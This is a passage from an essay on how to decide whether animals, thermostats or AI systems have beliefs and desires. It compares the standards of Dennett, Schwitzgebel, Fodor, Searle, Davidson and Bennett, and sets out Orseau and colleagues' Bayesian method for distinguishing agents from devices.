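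When we take Dennett's intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett attributes to the system beliefs in the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. For desires, we begin with basic ones, such as the desires for food, comfort and the absence of pain. False beliefs and odd desires need a special explanation. For example, someone may hold a false belief because a normally reliable friend passed on a mistake.

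Dennett claims that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this procedure reliably predicts. An obvious objection is that this makes beliefs too easy to have. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that we already knew it would not move, and invented the belief and desire to fit.

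Robert Nozick raised a more interesting objection by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything we do from the motion of our particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than engineers need to attribute them to thermostats, which seems to imply that we have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who doesn't know this has missed a real regularity. Similarly, someone who overhears a woman on the phone asking her caller to bring wine when he comes home with his boss can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian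 can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

Dennett has sometimes given critics reason to think he regards beliefs as useful fictions. Fodor and Lepore's *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* quotes a passage from his 1987 book that sketches an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, although we cannot manage without talking about them. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a more careful answer by asking what makes any pattern real.

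Dennett's first example is a set of printed frames, each with 900 dots. A program printed five black bars in each frame, then added a different amount of random error to each. We could describe a frame exactly by listing all 900 dots, but if it has few errors, it is shorter to give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. As the errors increase, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer makes the description shorter, and the pattern is gone.

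He then turns to John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Yet moving groups of cells could in principle form a computer that plays chess. An observer who realised this could predict what the grid would do by working out white's best move, instead of following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are patterns of this sort in what people do, and that they are real because using them makes prediction so much easier.

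Dennett also thinks such patterns have causal power. A sign reading "Free Lunch" might draw a crowd in New York but not in Tokyo, and what the sign leads people to believe predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does. Davidson's argument requires reasons to be causes, and if Dennett is right, a belief can be a cause without being a separate item in the brain.

The thermostat is still a hard case for this standard. Dennett accepts that it is a very simple believer, but points out that its states are about very little. The same control mechanism would regulate water, without any internal change, if it were attached to a water tank instead of a boiler. We could give it eyes to spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, it would suit fewer other jobs and its states would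 have a more definite subject. Dennett finds no point among these additions at which real belief begins.

Dennett's own test for patterns suggests a somewhat stricter view. "It believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer" is no shorter than "the strip bends and closes the switch", so we gain nothing by treating the thermostat as a believer. A dog is different, since a description of its nerves would be vastly longer than a description of what it wants. But one description can be slightly or much shorter than another, and the test does not specify how much shorter it must be. Millhouse (2021) thinks it remains unclear how far the account commits Dennett to the reality of beliefs. Millhouse proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. For well-established patterns, a short program would be enough.

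The most serious difficulty arises when two interpretations both work. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Their predictions are about equally good overall, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat it as an isolated miss, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gave her real beliefs. Many people will find this hard to believe when the question is whether somebody intended to die. It also limits what we can learn about motives from the standard. Davidson's poisoner wanted both to end Charles's pain and to be rid of him. If an explanation from either desire would predict his behaviour equally well, Dennett may have to say that neither desire was the one he acted on.

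### Disposition

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to having a character trait. A hot-tempered person responds angrily to small provocations and takes a long time to cool off. We don't suppose that her temper must also be a separate item in her head. Similarly, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge looks there if he wants one, offers one to a thirsty guest, and says that there is some if asked. He would feel surprised to find none, and he is ready to conclude that there is something in the fridge. Schwitzgebel calls this profile a *dispositional stereotype*. It includes dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have certain experiences and to make certain mental moves, such as drawing conclusions. On his account, to believe something is to fit its stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter in the context.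 *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) extends the account to desires, intentions and other attitudes.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having a belief, and someone can fail to show a disposition without lacking the belief. Joe may believe he has beer but be so stingy that he tells a visitor he has none. We excuse the denial because we expect him to have the other dispositions that go with the belief, and to admit to the beer if he stopped seeing the visitor as a threat to it. But if he sincerely denies having beer, with no misunderstanding or outside pressure, we conclude that he doesn't realise it is there.

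The account is most attractive when someone fits only part of a profile. For example, a mother says that her son does not smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home red-eyed and is apt to tell her therapist that she is worried. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but act as if they assumed otherwise. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they have the belief or that they lack it. On this account, once we have described what they are disposed to do, feel and think, there is nothing left to find out. Asking what the mother *really* believes would be like asking whether a man who loses his temper only at work is really hot-tempered.

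Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that beliefs are representations that the mind stores, and that it can store them in separate fragments that contradict one another. On their account, the person with the racial bias has both beliefs. One guides what she says and plans, and the other guides quick, low-level behaviour such as crossing the street. They also distinguish beliefs that someone has stored from those she could infer. Somebody who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 than to agree that there are eight, if she has to infer it. This prediction gives their account an advantage, because it shows how research could answer questions that Schwitzgebel treats as having no further answer.

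The dispute is partly about what we use the word "belief" for. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) describes it as a contrast between a superficial account, which identifies a belief with a pattern in what people do and feel, and a deep account, which identifies it with whatever causes the pattern. A superficial account is enough to describe the mother, but it is less satisfying when we want to explain why she lies awake, because lying awake is part of the pattern.

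Schwitzgebel's account leaves open how much an animal's inability to speak should count against its having a belief. The dog at the door will never say that its owner is coming. The account excuses physical incapacity, so a man who has lost his voice can still fit the profile of a belief he can't say aloud. But he can say the words to himself, and his other dispositions are unchanged. The dog's lack of language probably removes many more dispositions, including the ability to draw many of the conclusions a person could. The dog therefore seems to fit the profile partly, and would fit a simpler profile better.

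### Inner cause

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs must be real states inside the believer. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he set three conditions for the everyday psychology of belief and desire to be true. There must be states with contents, so that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. Those states must cause behaviour and one another. And the generalisations people use to explain one another's behaviour must be largely true of those states, for instance that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

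To explain how states could meet these conditions, Fodor proposed that thinking takes place in an inner code, or *language of thought*. On this view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains it, a dog that believes the cat is up the tree has a brain state with parts that stand for the cat, the tree and the relation between them. The main argument for the hypothesis is that thoughts are related in ways we should expect if they have reusable parts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that someone who can think that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange seems to use the same idea of tigers twice, and that anyone who can believe something can also hope for it or deny it.

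Dennett gave another argument for the hypothesis. Engineers find that making a system handle slightly more inputs or words can increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite, yet it copes with new situations and sentences almost without limit, so it must have some compact and extendable way of representing things. Human language is the only model we have of such a scheme. Dennett summed up the argument as "what else could it be?", and thought it justified investigating the hypothesis but not being certain of it.

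A machine that Ned Block described in 1981 shows why the inside might matter. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place by keyboard within an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Its replies are as intelligent as the programmers could make them, but the machine itself only looks things up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on what the behaviour is. (Language models generate replies that nobody stored in advance, so his example does not decide their case.)

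Nobody could build the machine. With 100 sensible things to type at each of 40 turns, its table would need 10^80 entries, about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's point was about what intelligence consists in, so the machine did not need to be practical. A defender of Dennett can accept this and add that, in the actual world, anything that converses well for an hour must be doing something cleverer than looking up its replies. Flexible behaviour would then be good evidence of belief without being what belief is. That seems reasonable, and it means that a judge who sees only behaviour needs some idea of how the system could be producing it.

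In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers states a version of the standard that is easier to apply to animals. A creature has a mind if its perceptions inform beliefs that interact with separate desires to select what it does. These beliefs and desires must be discrete states, with structures that reflect their contents and affect how the states interact. A butterfly that lands neatly on a leaf to lay her eggs may not qualify, because her perceptions may only be guiding a fixed routine. Carruthers argues that ants and bees do qualify, despite their size. Fodor's treatment of very simple organisms depends on the difference between representing something and merely responding to it.

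This standard fits best with Davidson's claim that reasons are causes, but it is hard to meet. According to the encyclopedia, Robert Stalnaker objects that if saying "Fido believes the cat is up the tree" committed us to sentence-like structures in Fido's brain, the remark would be far more speculative than it is. Elisabeth Camp worries that if Fido's thought that he is chasing a cat has reusable parts, he should also be able to think that a cat is chasing him, and perhaps he can't. Dennett suspects that language makes human beliefs look neater than they are, since the brain state behind a definite sentence may be much less definite. If so, requiring discrete, structured states could exclude much human thought as well as the dog's.

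### Consciousness

John Searle distinguishes three ways of talking about intentionality. A person who says "I am thirsty" reports a state that is about water regardless of what anyone else thinks, which Searle calls *intrinsic* intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai soif" is also about thirst, but like any sentence it has only *derived* intentionality. A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality, because the lawn behaves in some ways as if it wanted water but has no intentionality at all.

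In his best-known argument, Searle argues that a computer does not acquire intrinsic intentionality by running a program. In a 1980 article, he imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding.

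Many critics answered that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. He replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still understand nothing. Others suggested connecting the room to cameras and motors, so that its symbols would relate to the things they stand for. Searle thought this would only give him more symbols to sort. His replies persuade people who already think the man's ignorance settles the matter, but they are less effective against Dennett. He would judge the memorised system by how well attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts what it does, and he thinks richer connections with the world give states their subject matter. Allen also complains that the argument relies on a notion of understanding that is not entirely clear.

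Searle needed an argument separate from the Chinese room for the claim that consciousness is what the computer lacks. He noticed that we always think of a thing in some particular way, so a person can want water without wanting H2O, even though they are the same stuff. He thought that only conscious thought, not behaviour or facts about nerve cells, could determine which way she has in mind. He therefore proposed the *connection principle*, according to which an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious.

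This principle deals with the simplest objection. People have beliefs during dreamless sleep, and Carruthers remarks that since Freud most of us are willing to accept unconscious beliefs and desires. Searle can accept them too, if they could become conscious. States that could never become conscious are harder cases. Suppose the biased person can never become aware of her racist belief, but it still represents people as being a certain way and combines with her desires to make her cross the road. Searle would have to call it a brain process that only resembles a belief. But it explains everything we wanted a belief to explain, so there is a strong case that he has added a requirement that explanation doesn't need.

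Searle attributes beliefs and desires to dogs. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks we find this irresistible partly because dogs have eyes, ears and skin like ours, which presumably work in similar ways. He also thinks we could not otherwise make sense of what dogs do. If Fido goes on barking up the tree long after the cat is out of sight, he must still want the cat and think it is there.

But the standard is hard to apply to brains that differ from ours. Suppose scientists found the process that produces conscious beliefs in people, and then found a somewhat similar process in dogs. Similar behaviour could not tell us whether the process was similar enough, since Searle holds that behaviour is evidence only when it has relevantly similar causes, and we don't yet know whether the causes are similar. Carruthers, by contrast, credits bees with beliefs and desires but denies that they are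 phenomenally conscious, so on his account an animal can believe and want things without feeling anything.

### Language

Davidson set the most demanding standard. His main argument, which the encyclopedia takes from a 1985 paper, is that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and that having this concept requires language.

Davidson supported the first claim by considering surprise. If a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket and finds none, he is surprised. Davidson thought that being surprised involves realising that what one believed was false, and that nobody can realise this without some idea of what a belief is. His support for the second claim is sketchier. To have the concept of belief, a creature must understand that beliefs can be true or false, and so must grasp that there is an objective world that makes them true or false. Davidson suggested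 that it can grasp this only by comparing its own beliefs with those of others, a process he called *triangulation*, and that this process requires language.

Carruthers has a simpler explanation of surprise. The man first has the information that there is a coin in his pocket, and then the information that there is not. A mechanism that detects the conflict could widen his eyes, make him more alert and direct his attention to the pocket. Surprise is the feeling of these changes. The mechanism compares what he believed with what he now finds, without needing the further information that he believed it. This seems enough to undermine Davidson's first claim, since the case for it depends on surprise requiring that further information. Robert Lurz questions the second claim. People routinely attribute beliefs to animals that don't speak, so an animal might in principle do the same to another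 animal. Even unjustified attributions would be enough for triangulation.

Davidson also argued that we cannot say what an animal believes. We might report that Fido believes the cat is in the tree, but we could just as well say that he believes the small furry object is in the tallest object in the yard. A person who knew about the cat but not the heights of things would accept the first description and reject the second, but Fido can do neither. David Armstrong replied that we usually mean only to pick out the situation Fido's belief concerns, and leave open how he thinks of it. Experiments can also help show how an animal thinks of a situation. In Allen's example of a dog that has seen a squirrel run up a tree, the word "squirrel" has associations for us that it cannot have for the dog, such as being related to rats. If we find out which distinctions the dog makes, we can cancel the associations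 that do not apply. Carruthers adds that we may be unable to put some of Einstein's thoughts into words, and nobody takes this to show that Einstein did not have them.

Another reason for Davidson's doubt was that a belief about cats requires many other beliefs, such as that cats are animals and last through time. He thought that because Fido can't speak, we have no adequate grounds for attributing these beliefs to him. Critics answer that people's background beliefs differ too, so a requirement strict enough to exclude Fido may also imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing.

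Hans-Johann Glock's *Animal Minds: A Non-Representationalist Approach* argues mainly against the general position he calls *lingualism*. Lingualists hold that beliefs, desires and intentions require a public language, such as English, and that this follows from the concepts alone. Fodor's inner code would therefore not satisfy them. Glock argues instead that animals can have simple thoughts, the kind that can be expressed without words. A dog that digs where it saw someone bury a bone can show that it thinks the bone is there, but nothing it does could show that it thinks the bone was a bargain. This view keeps Davidson's plausible point that language makes many thoughts possible, without concluding that a creature without language has none. It also does not rely on representations in the dog's head, so someone can reject Davidson's standard without accepting Fodor's.

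### One dog under five standards

Suppose the dog goes to the door when it hears the car, but stays on the sofa if its owner is already in the room. When a neighbour comes in instead, the dog looks past the neighbour down the path. The table covers whether the dog believes its owner is about to come in and whether it wants to see her.

| Standard | What an observer has to find out | Verdict on the dog | What would change the verdict |
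|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation (Dennett) | Whether assuming the belief and desire predicts more than a simpler description does | Yes, since the assumption predicts both the waiting and the staying on the sofa | An equally short rule about sounds and smells that predicts as much |
| Disposition (Schwitzgebel) | How much of the profile of behaviour, feeling and thought the dog fits | Partly, since it waits and searches but cannot say or infer much | Signs that it expects its owner only in this one setting, or feels nothing when the neighbour appears |
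| Inner cause (Fodor, Carruthers) | Whether separate, structured states for what it expects and what it wants combine to produce the waiting | Undecided, because these observations leave the mechanism open | Evidence for such states, or for a learned link that runs straight from the sound to the door |
| Consciousness (Searle) | Whether the dog's expectation is conscious or could become so | Yes, because its senses resemble ours and its behaviour is otherwise hard to understand | Evidence that dogs lack whatever produces consciousness in people, which nobody yet knows how to identify |
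| Language (Davidson) | Whether the dog has a language, and with it the concept of belief | No | A good argument that belief does not require the concept of belief, such as Carruthers's account of surprise |

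## Checking whether a simpler mechanism explains the behaviour

People readily see motives in things that have none. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The experimenters made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures. They then showed it twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

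They asked the 34 people in the first group simply to write down what happened. Only one woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and she still called the large triangle "he" once. The other 33 described living things, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical version, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

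The experimenters told the 36 participants in the second group to treat the shapes as people, and asked them questions about the characters. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive or used a similar word, such as "bully", and 33 thought the disc had gone into the house out of fear or for protection. A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner and the disc had come to kill him.

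Only the first group's answers can show that people see motives unprompted, because the second group's instructions prompted them to. Even those answers don't show that anyone believed the cardboard shapes wanted anything, since the viewers may have been speaking figuratively. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film, because a purely geometrical one would have been too hard to follow. A description in terms of motives can therefore be convenient, and nearly everyone can agree on it, even when the things it describes have no motives. To find out whether such a description is true, we have to compare it with an explanation that doesn't involve motives.

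### The unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposes a rule for deciding when the explanation without motives should win. He calls it the *unity condition*. A system's intentionality is genuine only if some class of its inputs and outputs meets two requirements:

- A single account in terms of a goal covers the class. There is one kind of goal, *G*, and on each occasion the system behaved as it did because it thought that this was the way to get *G*.
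- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the class.

The thermostat fails the second requirement. Suppose it is set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 and opens whenever it rises to 70. This rule covers everything the thermostat does, and we can explain why the rule holds without treating 68 degrees as a goal. We could also say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room near 68. Bennett concludes that the account in terms of beliefs and wants is false, although he thinks philosophers can learn something by trying it out.

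A chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly is a less obvious case. It seems to want the fly and to think that this is how to get it. But suppose we discover that a single mechanism controls the whole performance: when a fly comes close, the tongue shoots out in a direction set by the fly's position. Bennett expects thoughtful people to respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and to stop talking about what the chameleon wants and thinks. He takes this reaction as evidence that the unity condition matches how we ordinarily use those words.

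An animal might get food in many ways, by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, depending on what it sees, smells and hears. Each behaviour may have its own mechanism, but no one mechanism is likely to cover all of them and nothing else. In every case, though, the animal does something that it has reason to expect will lead to food. If we know this, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit even when we can't predict how, so this animal meets the condition.

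Many real animals will fall between the chameleon and the versatile food-seeker, and Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree. If a goal unites thousands of mechanisms, we should explain the behaviour by the goal. If it unites only a handful, he calls the explanation permissible but not very good.

### Sensory and evidential kinds

For Bennett, a single mechanistic generalisation is one that links inputs of one *sensory* kind to outputs of one *motor* kind. We can identify a sensory kind, such as a certain smell or a dark patch in the visual field, from the stimulus alone. An *evidential* kind groups stimuli by what they indicate. A rabbit's smell, its sound and its fresh tracks in the snow have little in common as stimuli, but each is evidence that there is a rabbit to catch. Similarly, waving a tentacle is a motor kind, while doing something likely to bring food is an *instrumental*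 kind, because it groups movements by their probable result.

Bennett's *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) gives an example in which the sensory description is enough. Whenever an animal detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. This usually gets it food, but we can describe when it moves and how without mentioning food, so the behaviour gives us no reason to attribute a thought about food to the animal.

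Inputs have to be sorted by what the animal can sense, not by what we can. A researcher might notice that a predator attacks whenever another animal is frightened, and find nothing else that the occasions have in common. But frightened animals may give off a smell that the predator detects and the researcher does not. The inputs would then belong to one sensory kind.

Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines an animal that gives a particular cry whenever a black patch fills at least 1% of its view of a clear sky. It may have a fixed response to black patches, or it may be warning its group of a predator. To test for the fixed response, we show the animal the patch in different circumstances and see whether it still cries. We also look for other things that set off the cry. If we find dozens, explaining each with a separate fixed response becomes less and less satisfactory.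 We may then discover a sound or smell that was present every time, which would restore the simple explanation. But if all the occasions share is that each gave the animal evidence of a predator, we have reason to say that it thought a predator was near.

An animal can also be wrong, as when it cries at a toy kite and there is no predator for its behaviour to fit. Bennett allows for this by grouping the occasion with others that are relevantly similar for an animal with those senses, and in which there really is a predator. This matters because a belief must be capable of being false. But it also makes the check harder to apply, since with a loose enough standard of similarity, any failure to fit could be counted as a mistaken belief.

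### Objections to the condition

Donald Davidson objected that, on this view, a creature could lose its beliefs because somebody discovered a mechanism. Bennett replied that this confuses what is true with what we know, since the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists. If we find one in the chameleon, then it never had a belief about the fly for our discovery to take away.

We can have evidence that an animal passes without tracing its nerves, though this reply could be criticised for requiring more knowledge of nervous systems than we have. We can see that climbing and keeping still use the animal's muscles differently, and that it responds to sights as well as smells. If it gets food in enough different ways, in response to enough different cues, we can reasonably doubt that one mechanism produces all of this behaviour.

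Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still want them. Bennett distinguishes two such creatures. If the creature responds to one kind of stimulus with one kind of movement, he sees no strong reason to think that it wants anything. If it makes the same movement in response to many different signs of a fly, its behaviour does look like the pursuit of a goal, but it also meets Bennett's condition, since varied inputs are enough. He had earlier stressed varied movements too, and acknowledges that he modified his position in response to Peacocke.

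Bennett's answer to Peacocke's second creature is convincing. In his answer to the first, he mostly reports an intuition, and he still needs to explain why having only one mechanism should rule out belief.

Bennett's explanation resembles Dennett's reply about the Martians, who could predict every movement but would miss the patterns we can see by attributing beliefs and desires. Bennett adds that these patterns matter most when predictions are only approximate. A physiologist with nearly perfect knowledge of an animal's brain might predict that it will make climbing movements near a tree, but not that it will hold on and escape a predator. Someone who knows what the animal thinks and wants may be unable to say whether it will climb or lie still, but can predict that it will do something to improve its chances. When a single mechanism covers exactly the same occasions, as in a thermostat,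 attributing beliefs and desires reveals no new pattern.

That is a good reason not to attribute beliefs to the chameleon, but a weaker reason to deny that it has any. Suppose its one mechanism contains a state that represents where the fly is and a separate state that works like hunger, and the two combine to release the tongue. By the standard Carruthers applies to bees, the chameleon would have a simple belief and desire, however uniform its behaviour looked. Bennett could reply that separate states would eventually show in its behaviour, because the hunger could combine with another belief to produce a different action. That is probably true of most animals, but it might not be true of a creature with only one behaviour.

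Counting mechanisms is also not straightforward. A chameleon's tongue can go left or right, and Bennett treats this as one mechanism with an adjustable setting. He also points out that two mechanisms can share most of their physical parts, so a single brain can contain thousands. We are therefore counting links between kinds of input and kinds of output, and the total depends on how many settings we allow a single link to have. Bennett's allowance for degrees resolves some of this vagueness, but two researchers could still disagree about a creature that falls between the clear cases.

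Bennett himself came to think that the condition leaves something out. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates some forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. The generalisation about wards is true, but it explains none of his hatreds and gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he learns of. An animal's many ways of getting food might be a similar coincidence, in which case saying that it seeks food would explain nothing.

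Natural selection or learning could rule out the coincidence. Selection may have preserved these mechanisms in the animal's ancestors because they brought food, or the animal may learn by adding methods that work and dropping those that fail. Either would give us grounds to expect the animal to get food in ways we haven't yet seen.

### Morgan's canon

Bennett's unity condition is closely related to *Morgan's canon*, an older rule in the study of animals named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under the canon, if two hypotheses fit an animal's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one that attributes lower mental capacities. The unity condition applies this rule to the choice between attributing some mental capacity and attributing none.

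The canon also covers choices between two mental explanations. A monkey that gives a warning cry might want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb trees. If they always respond by climbing trees, the simpler desire is enough to explain the cry, even if the monkey sometimes cries when they are already in trees, since it may want them to stay there. Bennett would attribute a desire about belief only if the monkey cried in situations where its companions could use the information in various ways, and those situations had nothing in common except that information. He doubted that any nonhuman animal would ever meet this standard, but he did not consider that a fault in the standard.

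In 1990 Bennett thought that without Morgan's canon, the study of animal minds would be too undisciplined to be worth doing. A year later he had changed his mind about why the canon works. He now argued that if two hypotheses predict different behaviour, we should find out which prediction is correct. The canon may be good advice about what to expect in the meantime, but only because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple. It would be bad advice on a planet where most creatures that seemed to pursue goals really had sophisticated thoughts. He thought it might already be bad advice about young children and perhaps chimpanzees.

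Rival hypotheses sometimes make the same predictions. One might say that an animal lacks the concept of four, and another that it has the concept but something stops the animal from using it except when comparing groups of four with other groups. In such cases we should prefer the hypothesis that adds less, unless other evidence justifies the addition. This preference comes from ordinary scientific caution about complexity and not from a special rule for minds. Bennett's later view seems right, and it means that anyone who wants to dismiss an attribution of belief by describing a possible mechanism must also show that the mechanism predicts the behaviour as well as the belief does.

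### Comparing a goal with a rule by calculation

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system a *device* when we describe it by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when we describe it by a goal that its actions serve. We can describe any system either way, and their method calculates which description predicts its behaviour better.

Each rule assigns a probability to every move the system makes, given what it has just encountered. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole sequence of moves on that rule. Averaging over all the rules under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was at the start, gives a figure *D* for devices. For each goal, the method works out which moves would serve it best and assumes that an agent usually makes one of them but sometimes errs. Multiplying and averaging in the same way gives a figure *A*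 for agents. If the two descriptions start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose, for example, that a small robot makes five moves across a grid and ends up nearer its charging dock. The hypothesis that its goal is to reach the dock gives each move a probability of 0.9, while the rival hypothesis that it moves at random in one of four directions gives each move a probability of 0.25. Each move therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. If the odds start even, after five moves they are 3.6⁵, or about 605 to 1.

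The figure of 605 to 1 is correct, but it only compares the goal with the random rule. If there is a lamp above the dock, a rule that the robot moves to the brightest neighbouring square might also give each move a probability of 0.9. The odds between the goal and this light rule would then be even, and the five moves would provide no evidence for either. If the light rule gave each move 0.95, the odds would favour it by about 1.3 to 1. To test the goal against the light rule, we would have to move the lamp away from the dock and see which one the robot approaches.

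A rule's starting weight should reflect how many other rules were equally plausible before we watched the robot. A sceptic could invent a rule afterwards that lists the robot's five moves. This rule gives each move a probability of 1 and fits better than any rival. But there are 1,024 possible lists of five moves in four directions, and we had no reason beforehand to favour this one. If we divide the starting weight equally among them, the lists as a group give the observed sequence a probability of 1/1,024, the same as the random rule does. For the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues suggest halving a rule's starting weight for each additional bit needed to write it down. The same applies to goals. If we had considered four possible destinations equally likely, and the other three predicted the moves badly, the original ratio of 605 to 1 would fall to about 151 to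 1.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid of walls and corridors with four coloured balloons. The possible explanations for its movement were a goal of reaching one of the balloons and a rule that set each move based on the previous move and whatever was in front of the triangle. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a rule by more than 200 million to 1. They also favoured a rule when it followed the walls, although an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid them. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured a goal by more than 900 to 1. They still favoured a goal when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed.

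In another run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The rules predicted this path better than any fixed goal did. But when the experimenters allowed an agent's goal to change occasionally, goals predicted the path far better than the rules did. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the quality of the goal hypotheses as well as the rules.

The experimenters also had the triangle choose 100 moves at random. The method gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, yet both kinds of description predicted its moves slightly worse than giving every move a probability of one in four. A high probability for one description only means that it predicts better than the other, and both may predict poorly.

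Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline between device and agent, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Bennett treats it as a mechanism, because he favours the mechanistic explanation when there is a tie. His tie-break reflects a view about when we need to appeal to beliefs, which their calculation doesn't address.

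The grid experiments also treat an agent's errors as random slips, but people often err because they believe something false. A commuter who doesn't know that her station has closed will walk straight there, and a method based on the assumption that she is heading for the nearest open station would count most of her steps as errors. The general method can include agents with false beliefs, but its user has to specify those beliefs, which is harder than listing the four balloons in the grid experiments.

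### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it depends on which rules and goals an observer considers and how much weight she gives them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. It makes the broader claim that we can measure agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer has to make first.

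They describe four such choices, including where to draw the boundary around the system, for instance whether a person's stick is part of the person. The observer also has to choose which causes to include before she can say whether the system is the source of its own actions, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

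We still have to decide what counts as pursuing a goal, because we can find a goal to fit any behaviour. If a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, we can say that this is its goal. We can even say that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, if a system assigns every outcome a value of zero, every action is equally good, so anything it does is consistent with its goal.

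Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument shows that an observer has to make choices, but some choices are better than others. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with the robot's five moves, but it doesn't predict them. In Orseau's method, an agent with four equally good moves picks one at random, so this goal gives each move a probability of 0.25, and the robot's moves favour the dock goal over it by the same 605 to 1. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames. Their claim about agency also doesn't automatically extend to belief. If Fodor is right that beliefs are inner states with a certain structure, whether a system has them doesn't depend on the observer's frame.

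### When the best description misses the cause

Orseau's method would classify a sentry who walks along a wall all night, turning at each corner, as a device. A rule about following walls predicts her steps very well, but she is there because she wants to protect the building and believes that someone might break in. If an intruder appeared, the rule would fail. So when a simple rule predicts a system's behaviour better than beliefs and goals do, this is only weak evidence against beliefs if we have watched the system in one situation. The evidence is stronger if the rule keeps working as the situation changes.

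A system can also meet the unity condition without having beliefs. Block's conversation machine, which looks up stored replies, might meet it because no simple link between kinds of stimulus and kinds of response covers everything the machine types. Bennett considers the condition necessary but not sufficient, and thinks belief probably also requires a system to get from input to output in a certain way.

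Orseau and colleagues give an example from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its policy network proposes a move for a given position, and it plays well even without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, which makes it the more useful description. But the network might contain a state that represents winning, or it might only have learned which moves suit which positions. Watching more games might not tell us which, because either kind of network could make the same moves.

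## Telling information from representation

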